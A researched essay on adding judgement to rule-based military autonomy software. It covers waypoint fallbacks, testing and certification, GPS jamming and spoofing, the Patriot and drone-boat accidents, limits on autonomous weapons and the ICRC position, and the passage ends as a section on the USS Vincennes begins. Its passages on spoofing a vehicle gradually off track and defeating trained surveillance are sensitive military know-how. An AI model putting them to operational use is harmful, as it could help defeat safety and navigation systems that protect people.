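# Adding flexibility and judgement to rule-based military software under high uncertainty

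## What rule-based military software is and what judgement would add

Rule-based military software follows rules that people write in advance, each specifying a condition and the response it triggers. It steers drones along planned routes, keeps aircraft at a set height and speed, lands them, and brings them home when a radio link fails. The idea is older than the digital computer. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017), a paper on combat drones, traces it to 1913, when Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot that linked an aircraft's heading and attitude indicators to its elevators and rudders. By 1947 a US Air Force C-54 transport had crossed the Atlantic under automatic control.

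Rule-based military software works badly in situations its designers did not foresee, and war often produces them. Engineers, officers and lawyers disagree about how to make the software more flexible, and about whether it could ever exercise the judgement that a good driver, medic or officer uses in a case the manual does not cover. Fixed rules work well in the cases they were designed for, and they have other advantages that armed forces are reluctant to give up.

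### A resupply vehicle

Suppose a small unmanned ground vehicle carries water, batteries and medical supplies from a depot to a forward post six kilometres away. Before it leaves, an operator gives it a preset path of twelve waypoints, each a pair of map coordinates, to visit in order. Three if-then rules govern the drive.

- If an object stands within five metres on the track ahead, stop until the track is clear.
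- If no signal arrives from the operator's station for five seconds, begin the fallback behaviour.
- If the battery voltage stays below a set level for ten seconds, begin the fallback behaviour.

As a fallback, the vehicle turns round and retraces the recorded track to the depot. If it has lost its position, it cannot follow the waypoints or the track, so it stops and waits for a person.

The vehicle is invented, but its rules about lost signals and low batteries closely follow real ones. ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, a manual page for the ground-vehicle version of a widely used open-source autopilot, gives the same default times of five seconds for a lost ground station and ten for a low battery. The owner picks the response from a numbered list: do nothing, go home, stay put, or retrace the path. ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode* recommends retracing when obstacles may lie between the vehicle and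 home. Husain and Porter say that many military surveillance and combat drones follow waypoints in the same way. Aircraft cannot simply stop, so their fallbacks differ. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) lists circling or climbing to regain the link, returning to base, and flying to a safe area.

Engineers often build this kind of software as a finite-state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of modes and changes mode only when a listed event occurs. The resupply vehicle needs five modes.

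| Current mode | Object within 5 m | Track clear again | Signal lost or battery low | Position lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Wait, outbound | no change | Return | Hold |
| Wait, outbound | no change | Deliver | Return | Hold |
| Return | Wait, homebound | no change | no change | Hold |
| Wait, homebound | no change | Return | no change | Hold |
| Hold | no change | no change | no change | no change |

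The machine needs two waiting modes because its current mode is its only memory. With just one, it would have no record of whether the vehicle should drive on to the post or back to the depot once the track cleared. The table also has no column for a restored signal, so a person has to take control again before the delivery can resume, as with ArduPilot's vehicles.

### Why armed forces value such software

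The table has twenty cells, and an officer who has never written code can read all of them in a few minutes. Testers can put the vehicle into each mode, stage each event and compare what happens with what the cell prescribes. This takes twenty tests, plus some for events that coincide, so people can come close to checking everything for a small machine with a narrow job. Checking gets harder as software grows, because each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, and twenty such conditions give more than a million.

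In certification, which builds on this, an authority that did not build the machine accepts evidence that the machine is safe enough to use. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority regulates military unmanned aircraft and, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, classes each type mainly by the risk to life that it poses to third parties. A maker of rule-based software can offer such an authority claims that can each be tested directly, such as "it stops for any object that its sensor detects within five metres".

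Rules also make it easier to explain an outcome afterwards. Suppose the vehicle turns back at 14:07 and the post goes without water. An investigator can see in the log that the last signal arrived five seconds earlier, find the matching cell in the table, and fully explain what the software did. This doesn't settle whether five seconds was a sensible figure, but somebody can now raise that with whoever chose it. The US Department of Defense's directive on weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, similarly requires technologies "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", along with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Other kinds of software could meet those terms, but rule-based software meets them with the least effort.

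### Risk, uncertainty and an opponent

How much a machine can do with a table of rules depends on what its designers can know in advance. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military decision-making, Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) distinguishes decisions under certainty, risk and uncertainty. An artillery computer works close to certainty because, given accurate measurements, physics determines where the shell will land. Under risk, several outcomes are possible, but past experience provides usable probabilities, as maintenance records do for engine failures. Under uncertainty, people lack a reliable list of the possible outcomes, reliable probabilities for them, or both.

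Risk is fairly easy to handle. Suppose records show that the resupply vehicle bogs down on one trip in ten on the short track and one in fifty on the long one. If it carries 100 kilograms, it delivers an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90 kilograms per trip on the short track and 0.98 × 100 = 98 on the long one. A planner who cares only about the weight delivered should send it the long way. Nobody knows what will happen on the next trip, but the calculation is sound, and a programmer can write its result as a rule.

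The chance that somebody will leave a crate on the track after watching the vehicle stop for obstacles cannot be calculated this way, because the records contain no such case. If the trick works, people will repeat it, and if a patrol catches them they will try something else, so any frequency worked out afterwards may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. War adds this complication to ordinary uncertainty because opponents, unlike floods and worn bearings, can study the vehicle's habits. Ogîgău-Neamțiu points out that capable opponents break their own patterns once these become visible and exploit those of the other side. The idea goes back to Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) quotes him as saying that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts".

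More data can sometimes turn the uncertainty into risk, but only under two conditions, which the Australian defence scientist Darryn Reid sets out in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*. The process that generates the data must not change over time, and it must be regular enough for a long run of observations to represent the whole. Reid's slides are polemical in places, but this is a standard point in statistics. An opponent who adapts changes that process on purpose. A forecast of where roadside bombs will appear, built from the record of past attacks, may begin as a matter of risk and stop being one as soon as the bombers work out how the other side makes it.

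### Rules, standards and judgement

Lawyers, who have long argued over a similar difficulty, distinguish rules from standards. "Do not exceed 30 km/h" is a rule, because compliance depends on one fact, the driver's speed. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, and to apply it someone has to consider the road, the weather, the traffic and the reason for the journey. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that the difference is one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, typically from a court. In exchange for clarity, rules are both overinclusive and underinclusive. The 30 km/h limit forbids a harmless 35 on an empty straight road and permits 30 in thick fog beside a school.

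A programmer can code a speed limit as a comparison of two numbers. With a standard such as "drive reasonably", the software has nothing to compare until a person or machine works out what is reasonable for the particular road, fog and cargo. The software cannot wait for a court to decide this, because it needs the answer while the vehicle is moving.

Judgement means choosing well in a case that no rule settles, by weighing purpose, context and competing considerations. Imagine that the resupply vehicle is carrying blood for a wounded soldier and loses its signal 400 metres short of the post. Five seconds later it turns round and starts on the 5.6 kilometres back to the depot. The rule determines what the vehicle does but hardly settles what it should do, because whoever wrote the rule was not thinking about blood. A human driver would take the blood into account. She might guess that a hill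 is blocking the radio and carry on. She might suspect jamming, take that as a sign of an ambush, and turn back, or wait ten minutes under cover and try again. Two good drivers could choose differently, but both would consider what the delivery was for (the concern behind what armies call commander's intent), what the silence probably meant, and what harm could come from wrongly carrying on or wrongly turning back.

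Rule-based software already contains human judgement. Somebody chose five seconds rather than fifty, and returning rather than carrying on. ArduPilot also has a setting that lets a vehicle on an automatic mission continue after it loses contact with its ground station. People choose between these settings in advance, for all future cases. Adding judgement to such software means leaving some of those choices until the facts of the particular case are known.

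Judgement also differs from prediction, which machines already do well in many settings. The software makes a prediction when it estimates a 70 per cent chance that the signal will return within ten minutes, but deciding whether to risk the blood and the vehicle on that estimate takes judgement. *Automating the OODA loop*, named after US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, makes this distinction but adds that it blurs in practice, as commanders come to rely on what the machine has filtered for them. The article argues that automation is generally an asset where the information is good and the judgements required are precise and fairly predictable. It also argues that machines cannot supply the judgement that command requires, a claim that predates the current generation of language models and remains in dispute.

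Where force is involved, the law itself contains standards. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention. In the ICRC's view, the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions all depend on human judgement about the particular context, which people may not hand over to a machine. This argument doesn't cover the resupply vehicle, because the ICRC doesn't define a machine as an autonomous weapon just for navigating autonomously. American policy is looser. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), it aims to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", where "appropriate"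 is also a standard.

### Two senses of predictability

If military software exercises judgement during an operation, rather than only applying judgements its designers made beforehand, people lose some of their ability to foresee what it will do. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2020) describes the usual demand that an AI system do what people expect of it, for intelligible reasons. How much foresight people lose depends on whether they expect a particular action or only expect the system to stay within certain bounds.

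British doctrine from 2017 distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system, as the doctrine defines it, understands a higher-level intent and chooses among courses of action, so its overall activity is predictable although its individual actions may not be. The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn that publication and replaced it with *UK Air Power*, but the distinction is still useful. If the resupply vehicle has a planner that picks its own track inside a corridor two kilometres wide, with a speed limit of 30 km/h, the operator can no longer predict which track it will take. She can still predict that it will not enter the village outside the corridor, which may be what matters to the villagers.

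Fixed rules give less action-by-action predictability than the doctrine suggests. As Reid observes, a system can be fully deterministic and still unpredictable. The twenty cells specify what the vehicle will do if an object appears on the track, but the vehicle's position at 14:00 also depends on whether one appears.

Bounds on what software may do matter most where the stakes are highest, as with autonomous weapons. On the ICRC's reading of the law, commanders who use such a weapon must assess beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, which is feasible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. Husain and Porter want drones to learn their behaviour, but concede that nobody may be able to guarantee what a learning system will do. They propose filtering its output through a hard "not to exceed" boundary, but report no test of this design. A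 boundary also has to be tight enough to be useful, and it is only as reliable as the vehicle's sensors. If a jammer shifts the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the corridor it is confined to shifts too. Bounds alone would not satisfy the ICRC, which also wants states to ban weapons whose functioning people cannot sufficiently understand or explain.

### Five views on where judgement should come from

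The oldest approach keeps the rules fixed and leaves judgement to people, who set the task beforehand and step in when events depart from it. Another would extend the rules so that software can detect when events don't match expectations, then replan or change its goal. A third would give software roughly what a junior officer receives, a stated purpose and the authority to act within set limits, beyond which it must ask. Some engineers would rather train a policy than write one by hand, and add a simpler, verified monitor to override unsafe commands. The newest proposal is to use language models for the judgement calls, with the situation and purpose described in ordinary words.

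## How preset paths and programmed responses fail

Rule-based software fails in several ways, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. Writing a better rule fixes some failures, but others persist because the software lacks the information that the better rule would need, or because any fixed response will be wrong in some of the cases it covers.

### Too many combinations

Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations, so n conditions give 2ⁿ situations. The last column of the table shows how long a simulator would take to try them all at one per second.

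| Yes-or-no conditions | Situations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 24 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

One reason Husain and Porter gave in 2017 for moving combat drones away from hand-written rules was the "combinatorial explosion of possibilities that would require individual rules". They wanted future drones to evade interceptors, take over the role of a lost companion, and add or drop targets. These tasks involve many more conditions than following a route.

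The software doesn't need a separate rule for each situation. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no conditions describe the resupply vehicle's situation, but its rules check only four: lost position, lost signal, low battery and an object ahead. They don't check the other sixteen, which include rain, darkness and whether the cargo is urgent. Leaving aside the vehicle's memory of which way it was heading, its programmed responses can be written in four lines, which the software applies in order.

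- If the position is lost, hold. This covers 524,288 situations.
- Otherwise, if the signal is lost or the battery is low, return. This covers 393,216.
- Otherwise, if an object is within five metres, wait. This covers 65,536.
- Otherwise, drive on. This covers the remaining 65,536.

Testers can also use a shortcut to find faults that appear only when two particular conditions coincide. With twenty conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of values for every pair, and so to expose any such fault. These tests can miss faults that require four or five conditions to coincide.

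### The condition nobody wrote down

The four lines give the software a response to all 1,048,576 situations, but sixteen of the twenty conditions do not affect that response. Other conditions that matter may not be among the twenty. Suppose a wounded soldier has collapsed on the track. The vehicle detects an object within five metres and stops. Although it is carrying medical supplies, it only waits for the track to clear until its battery runs low, then drives back to the depot. The code has worked as its author intended, and a tester who used a crate to stage "object ahead" would have passed it.

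Once somebody has thought of this case, a programmer can add a rule that alerts the operator if the object is a person lying down. The rule would help if the vehicle had a camera, software that could recognise a person lying down, and a working radio. It would not help a soldier lying beside the track, or one standing there and waving.

The more durable part of Husain and Porter's argument is that designers may be unable to conceive of every scenario a drone could meet. They proposed a neural network trained first in simulation and then on data from real flights, but left it to a later paper to explain how to compile a wide enough range of training scenarios. Those scenarios can omit cases, as a list of rules can. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army article by West, Keene and colleagues, describes an exercise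 in which US Marines got past a trained surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The training data contained no such behaviour, so the system did not recognise the Marines as human. Learning may cover far more cases than hand-written rules do, but somebody still has to supply the cases or a way of generating them.

### Rules tied to particular sensors

Husain and Porter also objected that each rule checks the readings of specific sensors, so an army that adds or upgrades a sensor has to rewrite many rules. In the resupply vehicle's code, "object within five metres" might be written as "laser rangefinder below 5.0". If the army replaces the laser with a radar, a programmer must find and change every line that uses the laser.

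Engineers can avoid most of this rewriting by adding a layer of software that converts each sensor's output into a common description, such as an object's position, speed and type. Husain and Porter propose such a layer for their learning system, but it works just as well under hand-written rules. The rewriting therefore results more from poor design than from the use of rules.

But a common description does not make the sensors equivalent. A laser may register a thick cloud of dust as an obstacle, whereas radar penetrates the dust but may miss a plastic crate. Swapping the sensors changes how the vehicle behaves even though the rule stays the same, so somebody has to test the vehicle again.

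Fixed settings also cause trouble when the opponent changes equipment. West and colleagues give the example of a drone jammer whose operators cannot change its frequency band. When the enemy moves to a different frequency, the drones get through. They call systems that accept only pre-certified mission templates "inherently fragile", and want units to be able to update software between engagements, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of noticing a change. They think adapting during contact is unrealistic with current technology. An adjustable jammer would counter the change of frequency, at least from the next engagement onwards. It would not stop a drone that follows a preset path without a radio link, because that drone has no control signal to jam.

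### Missing and false positions

A drone can follow a preset path only while it has a correct estimate of its own position. Satellite-navigation receivers calculate position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. A jammer blocks out those signals with noise, while a spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

The resupply vehicle is programmed to stop when jamming prevents it from determining its position. It does what its designers intended, but the water doesn't arrive. An opponent who learns of the rule can use one transmitter to stop every such vehicle within range.

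Spoofing is harder to handle because it may trigger no rule. Suppose counterfeit signals shift the vehicle's estimated position 300 metres to the east. The software steers west until the estimate is back on the planned track. The vehicle is then driving 300 metres west of the track, while its log shows no deviation.

A better rule would catch the crudest attacks. The software could keep a second position estimate, based on the compass and wheel rotation, and treat the position as lost whenever the two estimates differ by more than a set distance. But wheels slip, so the second estimate drifts. If it drifts by up to 2 per cent of the distance travelled, it may be 100 metres out after five kilometres. A limit tighter than that will sometimes stop the vehicle when there is no attack, while a spoofer who shifts the position gradually can exploit a 100-metre limit to push the vehicle roughly that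 far off its track without detection. Even when the rule catches the deception, the vehicle has no trustworthy position, so it holds. To carry on, it would need another means of navigation, such as matching camera images to a map.

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that Anduril, an American maker of drones and autonomy software, said intense electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent early in the war in Ukraine. At that rate, an army needs about seven to ten drones for each hit. The figure comes from a company explaining its own products' difficulties. It doesn't separate jammed satellite navigation from severed control links, or preset routes from piloted flights, so it cannot show how much of the loss was due to preset paths.

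Anduril responded by substantially redesigning one of the affected aircraft. West and colleagues describe a quicker repair during a NATO exercise, after jamming had cut the main radio links of a unit of robotic vehicles. Technicians worked overnight to fit an optical link and radios that used other frequencies. In both cases people changed the equipment after the failure, and such changes do little to help a vehicle that is already on its way.

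### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of programmed responses in war involve Patriot, a US Army air-defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

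Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The computer analysed characteristics including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry, which found that the classification criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and that the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

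Another criterion was the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and listens for a coded answer. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's IFF set had most likely lost power. The crew didn't know, because some power failures may not have shown up in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure that disabled the whole set would have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

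The battery was also working largely alone, separated from its headquarters. The board called this "autonomous" operation, but the term did not mean that software was running the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

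Better rules would probably have saved the Tornado. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The senior officer who reviewed its findings recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Crews already had procedures for failed IFF but could follow them only if they knew it had failed. Programmers could also have stopped treating the lack of an IFF reply alone as a sign of hostility, since the cause could be a missile, a friendly aircraft with a broken set or a battery without the right codes.

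Other remedies involve a trade-off. The board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile is real, a crew that delays may lose its radar and be killed. Tighter criteria carry a similar risk if the enemy has a weapon that intelligence missed.

The second loss shows why correcting the first rule was not enough. On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports a summary of the military investigation, operators at one Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded the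 missile was coming towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that Patriot had misclassified this aircraft as a tactical ballistic missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would therefore have made no difference. Communication did not prevent the error either, because the batteries and the command centre were in contact and all of them were wrong. Even a rule requiring two batteries to agree would have allowed the launch. Agreement is good evidence only if the observers are unlikely to make the same mistake, and two radars of the same design may well make it.

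The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, pointed to a mismatch between Patriot and the conditions it faced in Iraq. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews learned to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition sorties. US Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one for every 20,500 sorties but 18 per cent of the units' eleven engagements. If a better rule had halved the errors without missing any missiles, one engagement in ten would still have hit a friendly aircraft.

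Hawley reports that, before these shootdowns, operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include the warnings. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing IFF, and improving the links between air-defence systems.

Similar errors can also happen under human control. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly Super Hornets over the Red Sea, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversight. Rushed training and failed equipment also contributed.

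### Rules that conflict

Sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose an unmanned vehicle is evacuating a wounded soldier across two kilometres of rough ground. One rule limits it to 10 km/h with a casualty aboard, and another requires it to leave at 40 km/h if it comes under fire. The journey takes twelve minutes at the lower speed and three at the higher. If the programmer gives priority to speed, a few distant shots will be enough to make the vehicle drive a patient with a spinal injury over rocks at 40 km/h. With priority given to gentle driving, the vehicle will take the full twelve minutes even under aimed fire.

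A more detailed rule could account for how close the shots are and how badly the soldier is hurt. It would settle more of these cases correctly if the vehicle had reliable information about both. The programmer would still have to decide in advance how much extra injury to accept for a given reduction in exposure to fire. Adding rules also means more checking for conflicts. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so twenty rules have 190 pairs, and a twenty-first rule adds twenty more.

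Engineers often avoid conflicts between rules by keeping them in separate modes, so that they never apply at the same time. This works only while the modes stay separate. A Navy spokesperson confirmed, in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop, that on 23 June 2025 an unmanned boat overturned the support boat towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that the autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea, but an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the boat switched into its autonomous mode.

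In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects. This rule is reasonable at sea, but a boat on a short tow line cannot follow it because the towboat moves with it. The drone sped away, swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain could not take control. Another towboat picked him up, and he was not seriously injured.

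The Navy's test teams afterwards added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Either measure might have prevented the accident, as might a check that stopped the autonomous mode from starting while anything was within 80 metres. The 80-metre rule doesn't explain why, after the capsize, the drone turned back and advanced quickly towards the towboat, which was the opposite of what the rule required. Manson says the reasons remain unclear.

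### Fallback behaviours in the wrong place

Programmers usually choose a fallback behaviour that is safe in most places. Stopping is safe for a robot in an empty warehouse, but a boat that stops will drift, possibly into the path of another vessel. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020), in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles*, quote a definition of an automatic system as one that "cannot place its actions into the context of its environment". They cite the loss of Autosub2, an unmanned submarine that disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf, as an example of the effects of unforeseen circumstances, though they do not blame a particular rule. A common emergency response for such craft is to drop weight and float up, which fails under an ice shelf because the ice blocks the way to the surface.

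The US Navy had similar trouble in May 2025, when thirty drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs during a launch and "automatically idled", according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

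The idling looks like a programmed fallback, but it may have been a side effect of the fault that made the boats reject their inputs. Anduril, apparently referring to the same event, said that several vessels had needed a tow because of a software fault and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large tests are the right place for such problems to surface.

A better fallback might have had the boats hold their positions under power or move clear of other traffic, though neither would work if the fault also affected the software that carries out the fallback. Shared software can also make many boats fail together. Suppose each of thirty boats has a one per cent chance of stalling on a given day. If the stalls are independent, the chance of five or more on the same day is less than one in 80,000. But a flaw in software that every boat runs may stop the whole fleet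 at once, and a fallback that is harmless when one boat stalls can then leave all thirty adrift.

Two months later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck it and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift and another approaching at high speed. The stall would have been only a nuisance if the moving boat had reliably detected and avoided stationary vessels. The Navy has continued to use such boats. Texas Standard's *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* reports that boats made by Saronic, which built one of the two in the collision, have carried out surveillance along the Iranian coast.

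A programmer could make fallbacks depend on where a vehicle is. A boat might idle in open water but hold its position under power in a channel, and a submarine might head for the edge of the ice before surfacing. These rules would be better than a single response for every place, but to apply them the software has to determine where the vehicle is and what is near it, and the fallback often starts because the software has lost that information.

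## The case for fixed rules with judgement left to people

Fixed rules do most of their harm in situations they don't fit. Engineers can write better rules, but commanders can also keep the machine out of those situations. A rule to keep 80 metres from everything works well for a drone boat in open water but is dangerous when the boat is under tow, so the crew can leave the autonomous mode off until the tow is over. People who favour this approach want to keep the software simple, restrict where and when it runs, and leave decisions that depend on context to a person.

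Restricting use also makes testing easier. Suppose the resupply vehicle's commander sends it out only in daylight, in dry weather, and on a fenced track that civilians do not use. Each restriction fixes one yes-or-no condition, which halves the number of situations to test, so ten restrictions would cut the vehicle's roughly a million situations to about a thousand. This only helps while the restrictions hold. If somebody cuts the fence, the vehicle may meet situations that nobody tested.

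### Limits on use

The usual limits cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale of use, supervision and the power to switch the machine off. They come from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they can also apply to unarmed vehicles if the type of task replaces the type of target. The table gives invented examples.

| Limit | Anti-tank weapon | Resupply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
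| Type of target or task | Armoured vehicles, never people | Supplies, never passengers |
| Area | One valley without farms or building sites | A corridor two kilometres wide |
| Duration | Thirty minutes, then it disarms itself | One round trip in daylight |
| Scale | Two missiles | One vehicle on the track at a time |
| Supervision | An officer watches the sensor feed | One operator for each vehicle |
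| Power to switch off | An abort command | A radio command and a button on the hull |

Well-chosen limits on where and when a machine is used can make up for its weaknesses. Wood (2026), in a paper on the ethics of autonomous weapons, describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks are active and farmers are probably not working.

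The limit on duration matters because the chance of a mistake grows the longer the weapon operates. Suppose a tractor enters the weapon's area once every five hours on average, at random times. The weapon then has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting one in half an hour and about an 86 per cent chance in ten hours.

Physical limits on a weapon hold even if its software fails. Wood points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits are easier to break. A boundary drawn on a map depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which a spoofer can shift, and an abort command depends on a working radio.

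Navies have relied on limits of this kind for decades. Phalanx and Goalkeeper are rapid-firing guns, developed in the 1970s without AI, that defend ships against incoming missiles. Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that people switch the guns on and set minimum and maximum values for properties such as speed and angle of approach. The guns then find and fire at objects within those limits by themselves. Crews use them as a last resort, against objects and not people, and can physically disable them. But the guns will also destroy a friendly aircraft that matches the settings, so the crew has to judge when it is safe to have them on.

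### Why the law is hard to put into software

An armed machine must also obey the law of war. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), a philosopher at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that following the law is much harder than it looks, because people do much of what it requires without noticing. Schieman identifies three obstacles for a machine.

Some rules require an action and others only permit it. In chess, white must move first, but a player whose pieces are suitably placed may choose whether to castle. Rules also vary in how concrete they are. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while an abstract rule such as "treat people with respect" implies countless narrower rules. The law of war contains all of these kinds. For example, soldiers may attack an enemy tank but don't have to, and a machine that treated this permission as a command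 would fire at every enemy tank it found.

The meanings of words also shift. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires forces fighting at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How much the rule forbids depends on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman cites research suggesting that people's use of the word depends on social norms, which differ between communities.

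The last obstacle is what Schieman calls global reasoning, the need to reconcile each rule with many others. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In campaigns against insurgents, however, rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be helping the wounded. They allowed this because such vehicles often also recovered weapons and intelligence from the scene of a fight. A soldier who sees men lift a casualty into an unmarked van has to weigh the purpose of the treaty, the local orders and what the men appear to be doing.

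Commanders may not care whether a machine understands the law as long as its actions comply with it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that robots need only do better than human soldiers, who sometimes break the law out of fear or anger. Schieman had some sympathy with this view, but he worried that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to "never target civilians", and that nobody could be confident it had learned the rule itself. He also expected such machines to cope badly with cases unlike their training examples, although he allowed that progress might come quickly. Language models have since become much better at applying written standards to unfamiliar cases, which weakens his point about shifting meanings, but it is still hard to confirm what a trained model has learned.

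Fixed rules largely avoid these obstacles because people deal with them before the software runs. A ship's gun compares a speed and an angle with stored numbers. An officer who has considered the law, the orders and the nearby air traffic decides whether those numbers are acceptable that day, so the gun does not have to interpret "reasonable precautions". This works for a gun that shoots at fast objects heading for a ship, but it would not work for the unmarked van, because no short list of measurements can distinguish a rescue from the recovery of a machine gun. In such cases the fixed-rule approach leaves the decision to a person, although Schieman concedes that soldiers find the law demanding too.

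### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants people to make such decisions, but mainly for a legal reason. Its paper *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* covers decision-support systems, which analyse information, make predictions or recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. The ICRC holds that, with these systems as with autonomous weapons, the law requires a person to determine whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may estimate the damage a bomb would do to nearby houses, but a person must decide whether that damage is acceptable, and that person and the commanders above them are accountable for the decision.

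This argument is about whom the law binds, so it would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Critics would have to argue that the law should change, or that a person already makes the required decision by choosing to launch the machine.

The ICRC's comparison of rule-based and learned tools partly favours rule-based ones, because they are easier to predict and explain. However, they are less useful for complex assessments that involve factors nobody could encode. Machine learning handles more complexity but is more likely to fail in ways testers could not anticipate.

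The ICRC wants the person in charge to be more than a "rubber stamp". It warns that one system may combine steps that several people used to carry out, leaving the last person to approve or reject a finished plan. Users therefore need to understand the system's weaknesses, check its output against another source, and have enough time to disagree with it. The ICRC notes that armies have reduced civilian casualties by slowing down, a practice they call tactical patience.

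### The USS Vincennes

Leaving judgement to people helps only if they judge well in the time they have. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died, according to Time's *blaming men not machines*.

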